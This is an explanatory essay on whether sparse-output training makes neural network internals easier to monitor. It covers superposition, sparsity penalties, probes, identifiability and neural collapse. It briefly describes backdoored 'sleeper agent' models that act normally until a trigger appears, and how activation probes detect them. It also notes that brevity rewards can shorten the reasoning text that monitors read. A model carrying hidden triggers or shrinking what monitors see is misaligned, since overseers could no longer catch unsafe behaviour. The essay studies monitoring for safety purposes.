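# Does training for sparse outputs make a model's internal representations more monitorable?

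## What are sparse outputs, and what makes a model's internals monitorable?

Part of a neural network is sparse when most of the numbers in it are zero, or when only a few of the available components take part in a given computation. Engineers have mostly wanted sparsity because a network with many zeros can run faster and sometimes handles new data better. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained models, want it because a computation that uses few components should be easier to follow. A developer can train a model to produce sparse outputs, or can force its internals to be sparse. It is an open question whether training for sparse outputs also makes the internals simple enough for a person or a program to read and monitor.

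Output pressure means any training signal that a developer computes from the model's outputs, or from the last step that turns internal features into outputs, and not from the inner layers. It is easy to apply because the developer adds a term to the training objective and leaves the architecture alone. Reading internals is slow. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the inside of an ordinary network as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) studied language models built with almost all weights at zero, and explaining each of three small mechanisms still took about a researcher-day. If output pressure made internals even partly easier to read, developers would get that benefit with almost no extra work. If it didn't, people could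 easily mistake tidy outputs for evidence of a tidy mechanism.

### A network with two neurons

A small example network takes in three facts about a sentence, each coded as 1 for true and 0 for false: the sentence is in French, it mentions a dog, and it is a question. The network passes these inputs through a middle layer of two neurons and must then output the same three facts. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned numbers called weights and adds up the results. This sum is the neuron's activation, and the pattern of activations across the layer is the network's representation of the sentence. A linear map called the readout then computes each output as a weighted sum of those activations, and a function called a ReLU replaces any negative output with zero.

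Suppose at first that the network ignores questions, so it can give each remaining fact its own neuron. A French sentence produces the activations (1, 0), a sentence about a dog (0, 1), and a French sentence about a dog (1, 1). "In French" and "mentions a dog" are features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally. Each feature corresponds to a direction, an arrow in the plane whose axes are the two neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) also treat features as directions in *Toy Models of Superposition*, though they tried three definitions of "feature" and did not firmly commit to any. Both neurons here are monosemantic, meaning that each responds to one concept.

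If both arrows are turned by 45 degrees, a French sentence gives about (0.71, 0.71) and a dog sentence (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both facts, which makes it polysemantic and confusing to anyone inspecting the neurons one at a time. But the arrows are still at right angles, and a readout that mixes the two neurons in the right proportions gives exactly the old outputs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this rotation in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to show that neurons can be polysemantic because of the choice of coordinates, even when features don't overlap.

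If the network also has to store the third fact, the arrows must overlap, because three arrows in a plane cannot all be at right angles. Storing more features than there are neurons, as overlapping directions, is called superposition. An even arrangement spaces the arrows 120 degrees apart, so a French sentence now gives (1, 0), a dog sentence (−0.5, 0.87) and a question (−0.5, −0.87). To report a fact, the readout measures how far the activations point along that fact's arrow. For a sentence with only the dog property, the result is 1 along the dog arrow and −0.5 along each of the others. The ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, so the output is exactly right. For a French sentence about a dog, however, both facts come out at half strength. A French question about a dog gives (0, 0), the same activations as a sentence with none of the three properties, so no decoder can tell those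 two sentences apart.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often facts are true together. If each fact is true of 5 percent of sentences, independently of the others, two or more are true in about 0.7 percent of sentences, whereas a network that ignored questions would be wrong on 5 percent. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in networks they trained. With five features and two dimensions, their network kept only the two most important features when features were common. It kept four, in opposing pairs, when each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, and all five, as a pentagon, at 90 percent. It is still a hypothesis that large language models do this too. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its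 own.

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that a researcher thinks carries out one behavior. In the version with one neuron per fact, the circuit for reporting dogs has one neuron, with one connection in and one out. After the 45-degree turn, the same behavior uses both neurons and four connections, even though the model's outputs are the same.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. On the turned network, a linear probe detects dogs without error. Under superposition, a probe that measures along the dog arrow with a threshold of 0.25 is still right for seven of the eight possible combinations of facts, and fails only on the French question about a dog.

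### What "sparse output" can mean

The phrase covers at least three different things, and a result about one of them does not automatically carry over to the others.

In the most literal sense, an output is sparse when few of its values differ from zero. For example, the small network outputs (1, 0, 0) for a plain French sentence. A system that tags each document with a few of ten thousand possible labels also has sparse outputs, and a developer can make them sparser by penalizing non-zero values during training. Language models don't quite fit this definition, because their last step, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities over all possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) and never gives exactly zero. At best, nearly all the probability is on a few tokens. Penalizing the sum of the probabilities would have no effect, since they always add up to one, so the developer would need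 some other measure, such as entropy, which is low when a few tokens hold most of the probability.

"Sparse output" can also describe a readout in which each output depends on only a few of the last internal features, however many outputs are active. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that each task needs only a small subset of the factors behind the data, and trains readouts that use few features. In the two-neuron network, each output depends on one neuron when each neuron represents one fact, and on both neurons after the turn. The output values are the same in both versions, so a penalty on the values can't favor either, but a sparsity penalty on the readout can favor the first.

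Lachapelle and colleagues prove more generally that if one set of features is an invertible linear transformation of another, the best-fitting unrestricted readouts make the same predictions from both. They call a representation disentangled when it has one component for each underlying factor, up to order and scale, and entangled otherwise.

Finally, a response can be short, such as one line instead of a page, or localized, such as a code change that touches only three lines of a file. Training usually encourages this with a reward on the finished text. A language model runs its whole network again for every token it produces, so a reward for brevity limits how many times the network runs but doesn't constrain what happens within each run. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the chain of thought counts toward the length, the reward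 can shorten the text that human or automated monitors read.

### Sparsity inside the model

Other methods constrain the model's internals directly. Most current language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which contain the neurons, transform the information at each position. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) constrains activations. Each MLP layer in its small language model has 8,192 neurons, and at every position the layer keeps the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Barez and colleagues describe training that penalizes non-zero attention links, so that each position draws on only a few others. Gao and colleagues constrain the weights, and in their sparsest models about one weight in a thousand is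 non-zero. A model trained without these constraints is called a dense model.

| Pressure | Where it acts | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Few non-zero output values | The output numbers | The readout and every inner layer |
| Few features feeding each output | The readout weights | How earlier layers compute those features |
| Short or localized responses | The finished text or edit | All the computation behind each token |
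| Sparse activations (Korznikov and colleagues) | The neurons active on a given input | Which neurons connect to which, and the attention links |
| Sparse attention | The links between positions in the text | What travels along the links, and the MLP neurons |
| Sparse weights (Gao and colleagues) | The connections between parts | How many neurons are active on a given input |

Real systems don't always fit neatly into one row. Gao and colleagues, for instance, also let only one activation in four be non-zero. The parts that a row "leaves free" still change during training, because training adjusts every weight in the model to lower the total penalty. Pressure for sparse outputs therefore affects the inner layers, but only through their effect on the outputs, so it doesn't favor one inner arrangement over another that has the same effect.

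### Counting zeros: L0 and L1

All of these methods need a number for how sparse something is. The natural one is the L0 norm, the count of non-zero entries. The usual substitute is the L1 norm, the sum of their absolute values. For the list (0, 3, 0, −1), L0 is 2 and L1 is 4. *Sparsifying Parametric Models with L0 Regularization* (2024) gives the ideal training objective in this form:

total loss = prediction error + λ × (number of non-zero weights)

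where λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for one more zero.

Ordinary training cannot directly minimize the number of nonzero weights. It calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Shrinking a weight from 0.30 to 0.29 leaves the count unchanged, so there is no slope to follow. The count changes only at zero, where it jumps. This is why Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, say that the L0 norm cannot go into the objective as it stands. The L1 norm, by contrast, falls by 0.01 on the same step. Its slope is the same for a weight of 0.003 as for one of 0.3, so its push toward zero stays constant as the weight shrinks, while the push from a squared penalty fades.

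In the two-neuron network, L1 is lower for the right version, which has one neuron per fact. Its readout for "French" and "dog" has two non-zero weights, each equal to 1, so L0 and L1 are both 2. After the 45-degree turn, the readout has four weights of size 0.71, so L0 is 4 and L1 is about 2.83. The sum of squares is 2 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

L1 is still a stand-in for the number of non-zeros, and it can mislead. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) points out that under plain gradient training, L1 produces small values rather than actual zeros. The Lasso, the classical statistical method built on L1, gets its exact zeros from a separate thresholding step. L1 can also be lowered by rescaling. Barez and colleagues describe this problem for sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite a dense model's activations as a sparse combination of many learned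 directions, but the two-neuron network has it too. Doubling the activations and halving the readout weights cuts L1 in half without changing the outputs or the number of non-zeros. Developers prevent this by fixing the scale of either the activations or the weights.

Other methods make weights exactly zero. Louizos and colleagues attach a random on-off gate to each weight and penalize the expected number of open gates, which has a slope that training can follow, unlike the count itself. Gao and colleagues keep the largest weights in every matrix after each training step and set the rest to zero.

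### Legible, monitorable, faithful

People who say that sparsity makes a model "interpretable" may mean any of several properties, and these come apart.

A model is legible when a person or an automated tool can correctly describe its individual parts. Korznikov and colleagues measure this for neurons. A language model reads the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and writes a description of the neuron. Using only this description, it then predicts which of 20 new passages activate the neuron. Guessing scores 0.5, and neurons from a dense transformer scored 0.605, so descriptions of ordinary neurons were only slightly better than guessing.

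A model is monitorable when a monitor with access to its internals can predict a stated property of its behavior with measured accuracy. This adapts the definition used in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026): "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". That paper takes the definition from earlier work on monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The property might be an outcome (such as cheating on a coding task), a step the model took, or a reason for its answer.

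Monitorability depends on the property being monitored and the monitor used. Shi and colleagues analyze an extreme case in which two independent features share a single neuron, with one pushing its activation up and the other pushing it down. A linear estimate of either feature's strength explains at most half of the variance, no matter how rare the features are. Adding a ReLU to the estimate raises this to about 95 percent when each feature is present 5 percent of the time. A low score from a linear estimate is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing.

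The turned network is monitorable even though its neurons aren't legible. Neither neuron has a clean description, but a linear probe recovers both facts perfectly. Full-scale models can also be monitored without legible neurons. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment on "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the input. Researchers took the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of simple contrasting prompts, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether it was doing something dangerous, and used that one direction as a detector. Without anyone first having to explain the mechanism, it separated triggered from normal behavior with an AUROC above 99 percent, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered case outscored a randomly chosen normal one more than 99 times in 100. Google's misuse probes also run on Gemini, which nobody can read neuron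 by neuron. The work in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) helped to develop these probes, although earlier designs failed when inputs grew much longer than the ones in their training data.

There is a similar gap for monitors that read text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that refines many tokens at once instead of writing them in order. It found that how the model reaches an answer is harder to reconstruct than it is for Gemma 4, the corresponding ordinary model, but that the two are about equally monitorable.

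A network can also be legible without being monitorable. In the first version of the small network, which ignores questions, both neurons have perfect short descriptions. But if the property to monitor is "the network's report is wrong", a monitor that reads only the two activations can't predict it. The report is wrong whenever the sentence is a question, and questions don't affect either activation.

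An explanation is faithful when it describes the computation the model really performs. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. It gives the example of a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations, whose output may be persuasive even though nothing ties it to the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can be unfaithful even when the parts it describes are legible. If the small network had a third neuron that responded only to questions and had outgoing weights of zero, the neuron would be perfectly legible and a probe would read it without error. Yet the explanation "the network uses this neuron to report questions" would be false, because the neuron couldn't affect the output. A faithful explanation can also be unreadable, as a complete printout of every multiplication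 in a large model would be.

Faithfulness is harder to test than to define. Korznikov and colleagues measure it as the share of an output's original probability that remains after some neurons are set to zero. Given a story opening about a hungry boy who went looking for something, their model assigns the next word, "eat", a probability of 0.98. When they set every MLP neuron outside an 11-neuron circuit to zero, "eat" kept 95 percent of that probability. When they removed only those 11 neurons, it kept 20 percent. These results are good evidence that the circuit is enough to produce the output and mostly needed for it, but a researcher's explanation of what the 11 neurons do needs separate tests. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy, and different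 proxies can lead to different conclusions.

Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels, from lowest to highest. The first is that activations carry some information about the feature, and the second is that a specified kind of decoder can read it accurately. The third is that a method recovers the feature's actual direction, the fourth is that a reconstruction can replace the activations without changing the model's behavior, and the fifth is that intervening on the feature changes behavior. The sixth is that an account correctly predicts the results of interventions that weren't used to build it. A working monitor needs only the first two levels, but a faithful explanation needs the sixth, which high probe accuracy does not establish.

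## Do a model's outputs determine how it works inside?

The 45-degree rotation in the two-neuron network changed the neurons but not the outputs, so any loss computed from the outputs has the same value for the readable version as for the other. The same kind of change is possible in any model that ends in a linear readout.

### Mixing the features without changing the outputs

If a model's last internal features are f and its readout matrix is W, its output is Wf. Any invertible matrix L mixes the features in a way that its inverse, L⁻¹, can undo. If the earlier layers compute Lf instead of f, and the readout changes to WL⁻¹, the output is WL⁻¹Lf, which is still Wf.

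Suppose f = (2, 3) and W = (1, 0), so the model outputs its first feature, 2. Let L = [[1, 1], [1, −1]], which replaces the two features with their sum and difference. The mixed features are (5, −1), the new readout is (0.5, 0.5), and the output is still 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2. On a second input with f = (4, 1), the mixed features are (5, 3), and both versions output 4. Someone watching only the first mixed neuron would see 5 both times, even though the output doubled.

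Fitting the readout to data doesn't remove this freedom. Lachapelle and colleagues prove in Proposition 2.2 that the best-fitting readouts make the same predictions from f and from Lf. The result holds for a dataset of any size, provided each fit has a unique solution, so adding examples can't determine which representation the model uses. A penalty on the number of non-zero readout weights can distinguish the two representations, because (1, 0) has one non-zero weight and (0.5, 0.5) has two.

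The algebra assumes that the earlier layers can compute the mixed features. A layer that ends in a ReLU never outputs −1, so that architecture would rule out this L. It would still allow reordering the neurons, or doubling one neuron's activation and halving its outgoing weights.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Changing L only rearranges the last features, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two entire networks with the same behavior. Each network takes a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the center, and outputs that pixel's color. Running either network on every pixel produces the same picture, which is a complete record of the network's outputs on that grid.

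The first network came from Picbreeder, a website that showed visitors 15 images at a time and let them choose the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm then altered and combined the networks that generated the chosen images. After many generations, this process produced an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network as a standard layered network that performs exactly the same computation. They then gave the same architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, using every pixel of a 256 × 256 image at each of 100,000 steps. The trained network's skull looks the same as the evolved network's.

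Because the network's only input is a position, each neuron's activations also form an image, which Kumar and colleagues made by running every pixel through the network and coloring it by the neuron's activation. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the images show irregular patches with a lot of fine, meaningless detail, and the left and right halves don't match until the output layer, after 12 layers of computation. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. The network computes one regularity, such as the shape shared by both halves of the face, in several disconnected pieces (fractured), and parts that should be independent interfere with each other (entangled).

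Kumar and colleagues also swept one weight at a time across a range of values and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture, usually breaking its symmetry. They chose the most favorable examples for each network and published the full set of sweeps. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network only swings the stem around the top of the apple. Networks trained with only ReLU neurons were also disordered.

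The trained network could have orderly features that are mixed together by some linear map L. Kumar and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they redrew each layer along its principal components, the perpendicular directions in which its activations vary most. The pictures became slightly tidier but were still far less orderly than those from the evolved network. Second, instead of sweeping a single weight, they swept a random column of a weight matrix in a random direction, which is equivalent to rotating the features at random and then changing one weight. The evolved network's skull image still changed in meaningful, symmetric ways, while the trained network's image still lost its structure.

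The second check is good evidence about symmetry. If the network uses the same computation for both halves of the skull, almost any change to that computation should affect both. The check is weaker evidence about whether the trained network has separate features for the mouth and the eyes. Even if some basis separated those features, a random direction would mix them, and the principal components need not match that basis. Both checks cover only rotations, not every invertible L. Kumar and colleagues also judged order and disorder by eye.

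The two networks' histories also differed in several ways. People guided the evolved network's selection, it grew gradually, and symmetry appeared in its lineage long before the skull did. The other network was trained to match one fixed target by minimizing squared error. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same kind of evolutionary algorithm, given Picbreeder images as explicit targets, produced larger networks than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target matters more than gradient descent itself, but it doesn't isolate the cause.

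The bigger limitation is that each network learned only one image. Nothing in the training data required the two halves of the skull to vary together, so a network was not penalized for storing them separately. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might unify the representation, or might only produce more fracture with a lower loss. The experiment shows that networks with identical behavior can have very different internals, but it does not establish how often large models end up with fractured representations.

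The paper's evidence about language models is mostly behavioral. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but answered 10 instead of 9 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese in all three trials. GPT-4 gets these right. By the paper's own argument, however, its correct answers don't show whether it has one procedure for adding or several. Thomas (2025) argues on theoretical grounds in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* that fitting data systematically produces fractured representations, because the data don't determine how a model represents them internally, but offers no experiments.

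### What the outputs do determine

Outputs can still reveal a lot about the last layer. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) studied models that score each possible answer y as f(x)·g(y) and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax. In a language model, x is the text so far, f(x) is the vector of last-layer features, y is a candidate next token, and g(y) is the vector of that token's readout weights. They proved that if two such models assign the same probabilities to all answers on all inputs, and the answers are diverse enough, then the two models' last-layer features are related by an invertible linear map.

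The proof is short. For any two answers A and B, the softmax's shared denominator cancels when one probability is divided by the other, leaving

log [p(A given x) / p(B given x)] = (g(A) − g(B))·f(x)

If two models give the same probabilities, the left side of the equation is the same for both. Each pair of answers therefore gives one linear equation connecting the first model's features to the second's. If each model has M features, M independent equations are enough to solve for one model's features in terms of the other's.

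M independent equations require at least M + 1 possible answers. This requirement is the main part of what Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has 768 last features and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, so it has more than enough answers. A yes-or-no classifier with 768 features would give only one equation, which would leave the features almost completely undetermined. The theorem also doesn't cover the skull networks, because they output three color values by regression instead of probabilities over many answers.

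Together with the invariance result, this means that the outputs of a softmax model with enough answers determine its last-layer features up to an invertible L, but can't determine L itself. This ambiguity is a much bigger problem for someone trying to read individual neurons than for someone using a linear probe, because the probe can absorb L into its weights.

Roeder and colleagues tested how closely trained networks match the theorem's prediction. In a simulation with 18 classes and two features, two networks with different random starting weights reached nearly perfect linear agreement after about 4,000 steps. With small image models, agreement rose with the amount of data and the number of hidden units (64 to 8,192). They then compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. After the best linear matching, the last layers were much more strongly correlated across models than three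 earlier layers were.

That difference between layers matters for monitoring because most of the computation happens in the earlier layers, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also requires the two models' probabilities to be exactly equal, and gives no bound on how far apart the features can be when the probabilities are only close.

### Do large models converge anyway?

Models might develop similar internals even though the loss doesn't require it. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They describe a representation by its kernel, the table of similarities between every pair of inputs. To compare two models, they find each input's nearest neighbors in each model and measure how much the two lists overlap.

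Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They also compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions, and found that better language models had representations more like those of vision models. This would be surprising if a model's internals were arbitrary, because the two kinds of model were trained on different types of input.

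One of their explanations, which bears directly on output pressure, is that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks should leave fewer possible representations. That is plausible, but it can't remove the last ambiguity. If fifty tasks share the same features and L is applied to those features, each task's readout can absorb L⁻¹ without changing any outputs.

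Later tests have weakened the evidence for convergence but haven't settled the question. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that wider models can score as more similar by chance, and that deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. They estimated the chance score by shuffling which caption went with which image, then corrected for it. One common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of pairwise similarities at once. After the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between nearest-neighbor overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

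Even the neighbor result depends on how fine the tested distinctions are. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the image-caption comparison with far more examples. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5 percent of their ten nearest neighbors with 1,024 pairs, but 0.8 percent with 15 million. The larger collection contains much closer matches for every input, so sharing the same ten neighbors requires agreement on finer distinctions. When the number of neighbors grew with the collection, agreement stayed stable. Koepke and colleagues interpret this to mean that the two kinds of model share broad categories, such as cars, but organize the examples within each category differently. They also found that the upward trend levels off for recent language models.

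*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that relationships between inputs do converge beyond the local scale. Part of its evidence comes from spanning trees, which connect all the inputs using the shortest total length of links. The most recent analysis, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), found that about 88 percent of the tree links shared by vision and language models come from nearest-neighbor links, so the spanning-tree measure mostly repeats the nearest-neighbor measure.

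Shi and colleagues also found that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues can erase or even reverse a real trend when applied to the best-matching pair of layers. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, though neither number is precise because the comparison included only three model sizes. When Shi and colleagues compared layers at fixed depths, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four model families. They regard convergence of the overall geometry as an open question.

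But two models could converge completely on these measures and still differ in how readable their neurons are. The earlier inputs, with features (2, 3) and (4, 1), have a kernel similarity of 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 11. L mixes these features into (5, −1) and (5, 3), whose similarity is 22, twice as much, and this L doubles every other similarity too. CKA ignores such changes of scale, and the neighbors stay in the same order, so both measures would rate the two versions as identical, even though each neuron carries one feature in the original version and a mixture in the other.

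There is some evidence that individual neurons match across models. Huh and colleagues cite work on "Rosetta Neurons", which respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models. Matching kernels can't explain this, because rotating a representation changes what each neuron responds to without changing the kernel. Something else in the architecture or training must favor those particular axes.

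### What breaks the tie

Training always produces one set of weights, even when infinitely many would achieve the same loss. *From Plato to Aristotle* includes an experiment on what determines which set training produces. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders, which compress an input with one matrix and reconstruct it with another. An invertible change to the compressed features leaves the reconstruction the same, as long as the second matrix compensates.

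When gradient descent takes very small steps, it provably preserves a particular imbalance between the two matrices. The starting weights therefore influence which solution the network reaches, however much data it is trained on. Without any penalty on the weights, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite dataset size agreed closely enough on neighbors or distances to pass the test. None of 500 pairs passed in the limit of unlimited data either. With weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, runs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples onward. Very small starting weights had the same effect.

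The effect was less clear-cut in image classifiers. With weight decay and 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on neighbors and on distances. Without weight decay, all 96 pairs still agreed on neighbors, which contradicted the prediction Shi and colleagues had registered in advance. Ordinary training can evidently narrow the possible internal representations more than the linear theory suggests.

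Weight decay still can't determine the axes, because a rotation leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, as in the two-neuron network. Two runs can therefore have all the same distances but completely different neurons. Training can only favor readable neurons through something that rotation changes, such as the number of zeros in the readout or in the activations.

A penalty on output values can change which function the model learns, and a model that must output mostly zeros may need different features from one that doesn't. But different internal arrangements can compute the same function, and the penalty is the same for all of them. Training for sparse outputs can therefore make the internals legible only if the architecture, the optimizer or another penalty also favors a legible arrangement.

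## Do sparse answers leave tidier representations beneath them?

Image classifiers usually learn from one-hot labels, which are as sparse as possible, with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. If the classes are cat, dog and truck, the label for a photo of a cat is (1, 0, 0). Networks that train on one-hot labels for long enough develop a very regular last layer. However, the zeros don't seem to be the cause, and the regularity can remove details that a monitor needs.

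### Softmax and sparsemax

Suppose a classifier's scores for cat, dog and truck are 1.4, 1.0 and 0. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, which gives 4.06, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by the total, 7.77. The probabilities are 0.52, 0.35 and 0.13. Powers of e are always positive, so softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero.

*From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) introduced sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that returns the set of probabilities closest to the scores in straight-line distance. Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero, with τ chosen so that the results add up to 1. Suppose the scores are 1.4 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0 for truck. If only cat and dog are above the threshold, then (1.4 − τ) + (1.0 − τ) = 1, so τ = 0.7. The truck score is below 0.7, as assumed, so the probabilities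 are 0.7 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0 for truck.

The two functions also train a network differently. Each has a matching loss, and under both losses the gradient for a class's score is its predicted probability minus its label. If the photo shows a cat, the gradient for the truck score is 0.13 under softmax, so training pushes that score down, but it is zero under sparsemax. If the cat score rises to 2.4, sparsemax outputs (1, 0, 0) and its loss is zero, as it is whenever the correct class leads by at least 1. Softmax gives cat a probability of only 0.75, and its loss stays above zero however large the lead becomes. *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* (2019) shows that the entmax functions, which lie between softmax and sparsemax, also reach zero loss once the lead is large enough.

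Because of this cutoff, training with sparsemax constrains a network's last-layer features less than training with a dense output function. One cat photo might have the scores (2.4, 1.0, 0) and another (3, 0, 1.5). Sparsemax outputs (1, 0, 0) for both with zero loss, so the loss doesn't push the network to represent the photos alike. The outputs also reveal less about the last layer. The identifiability proof of Roeder and colleagues recovers differences between scores from ratios of probabilities, which doesn't work when a probability is zero.

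No published study appears to have compared the inner layers of matched models, some trained with a sparse output function and some with softmax. Martins and Astudillo tested the sparsemax loss on linear classifiers, which have no inner layers, and otherwise used sparsemax inside attention. *Speeding Up Entmax* (2021) trained translation models with entmax outputs, but tracked how sparse the outputs were and how large the scores were. *MultiMax* (2024) changed the output function of a six-layer language model that already had modified attention, and evaluated the change by perplexity, a measure of prediction error, which fell from 29.0 to 28.7. The best available evidence comes from networks trained on one-hot labels with various other losses.

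### Neural collapse

Many developers keep training a classifier after it labels nearly every training image correctly. The softmax loss is still above zero at that point, so the weights keep changing. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured what happens to the last layer during this phase. They trained 480 networks from three families of image classifier (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They found four changes, which they named neural collapse:

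1. The activations for images of the same class converge on their average, the class mean. Papyan and colleagues compared the spread within classes to the spread between class means, and this ratio kept falling.
2. The class means become equally long, measured from the overall average, and spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible. Three classes form the same triangle as the three facts stored in two neurons, with arrows 120 degrees apart. For C classes, the cosine of each angle is −1/(C − 1), so ten classes are about 96 degrees apart.
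3. The readout's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
4. The network's decision becomes the same as choosing the nearest class mean. Papyan and colleagues checked this on test images, where the two rules disagreed less and less often.

Abrahao (2026) points out in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that if C vectors are centered on their average and equally long, their average pairwise cosine must be −1/(C − 1), however they are arranged. An average cosine near that value is therefore not evidence of collapse. This objection doesn't apply to Papyan and colleagues' result, because they measured how far the individual cosines were from the predicted value.

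Theorists explain collapse with a simplified model in which the last-layer features can take any values. The softmax loss always falls as the correct class's lead grows, while weight decay penalizes large features and weights. Without weight decay, features and weights tend to grow without limit, as *Are All Losses Created Equal* (2022) notes. With weight decay, a cat photo's features have a best position, which is the same for every cat photo because the simplified model uses only the image's label.

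Neural collapse produces a simple geometry, and Papyan and colleagues list better interpretability among its benefits. But their definition counts any rotation of the arrangement as equally collapsed, so even complete collapse doesn't make individual neurons interpretable.

### What a monitor gains and loses

After collapse, a linear probe can easily read the class from the activations. This is not very useful, because the network already outputs the class, and monitors are mostly needed for properties that aren't in the output. For example, if every cat photo produces the same last-layer activations, no probe on that layer can detect whether a cat photo was taken indoors.

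Real networks don't collapse completely, especially on new inputs. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that a ResNet's collapse on its training images did not carry over to test images. How much detail a probe can still recover therefore has to be measured.

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, provide the most direct evidence. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine different losses, eight networks per loss. They then froze each network and trained linear classifiers on its last hidden layer to recognize classes from other datasets, such as types of food and models of car. These classifiers in effect probe for details that the original labels didn't require. Kornblith and colleagues also measured class separation as 1 minus the ratio of the average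 distance within classes to the average distance overall, so complete collapse would give a score of 1.

| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Class separation | Probe accuracy, food (%) | Probe accuracy, cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0 | 0.349 | 74.6 | 60.3 |
| Softmax with label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 72.7 | 54.8 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 62.0 | 36.7 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 39.8 | 15.3 |

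Across all nine losses, greater class separation went with lower average probe accuracy (rank correlation −0.93). The same pattern appeared within a single loss, cosine softmax, which computes scores from angles and has a temperature setting that controls how strongly training separates the classes. Raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.08 increased separation from 0.236 to 0.770 and reduced probe accuracy on cars from 62.9 to 25.7 percent. ImageNet accuracy rose from 74.9 to 77.6 percent, so a developer who looked only at the outputs would have preferred the network from which probes could read less detail.

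Squared error comes closest to training for sparse outputs, because it pushes the scores of all 999 wrong classes toward zero. Less than 25 percent of the last hidden layer's activations were non-zero under squared error, compared with 92.8 percent under softmax. A loss on the outputs can evidently make internal activations much sparser without penalizing them directly. But cosine softmax and another loss that normalizes the scores also made the activations much sparser, and the probes became less accurate under all three losses. Kornblith and colleagues didn't test whether people could describe the sparser neurons more easily.

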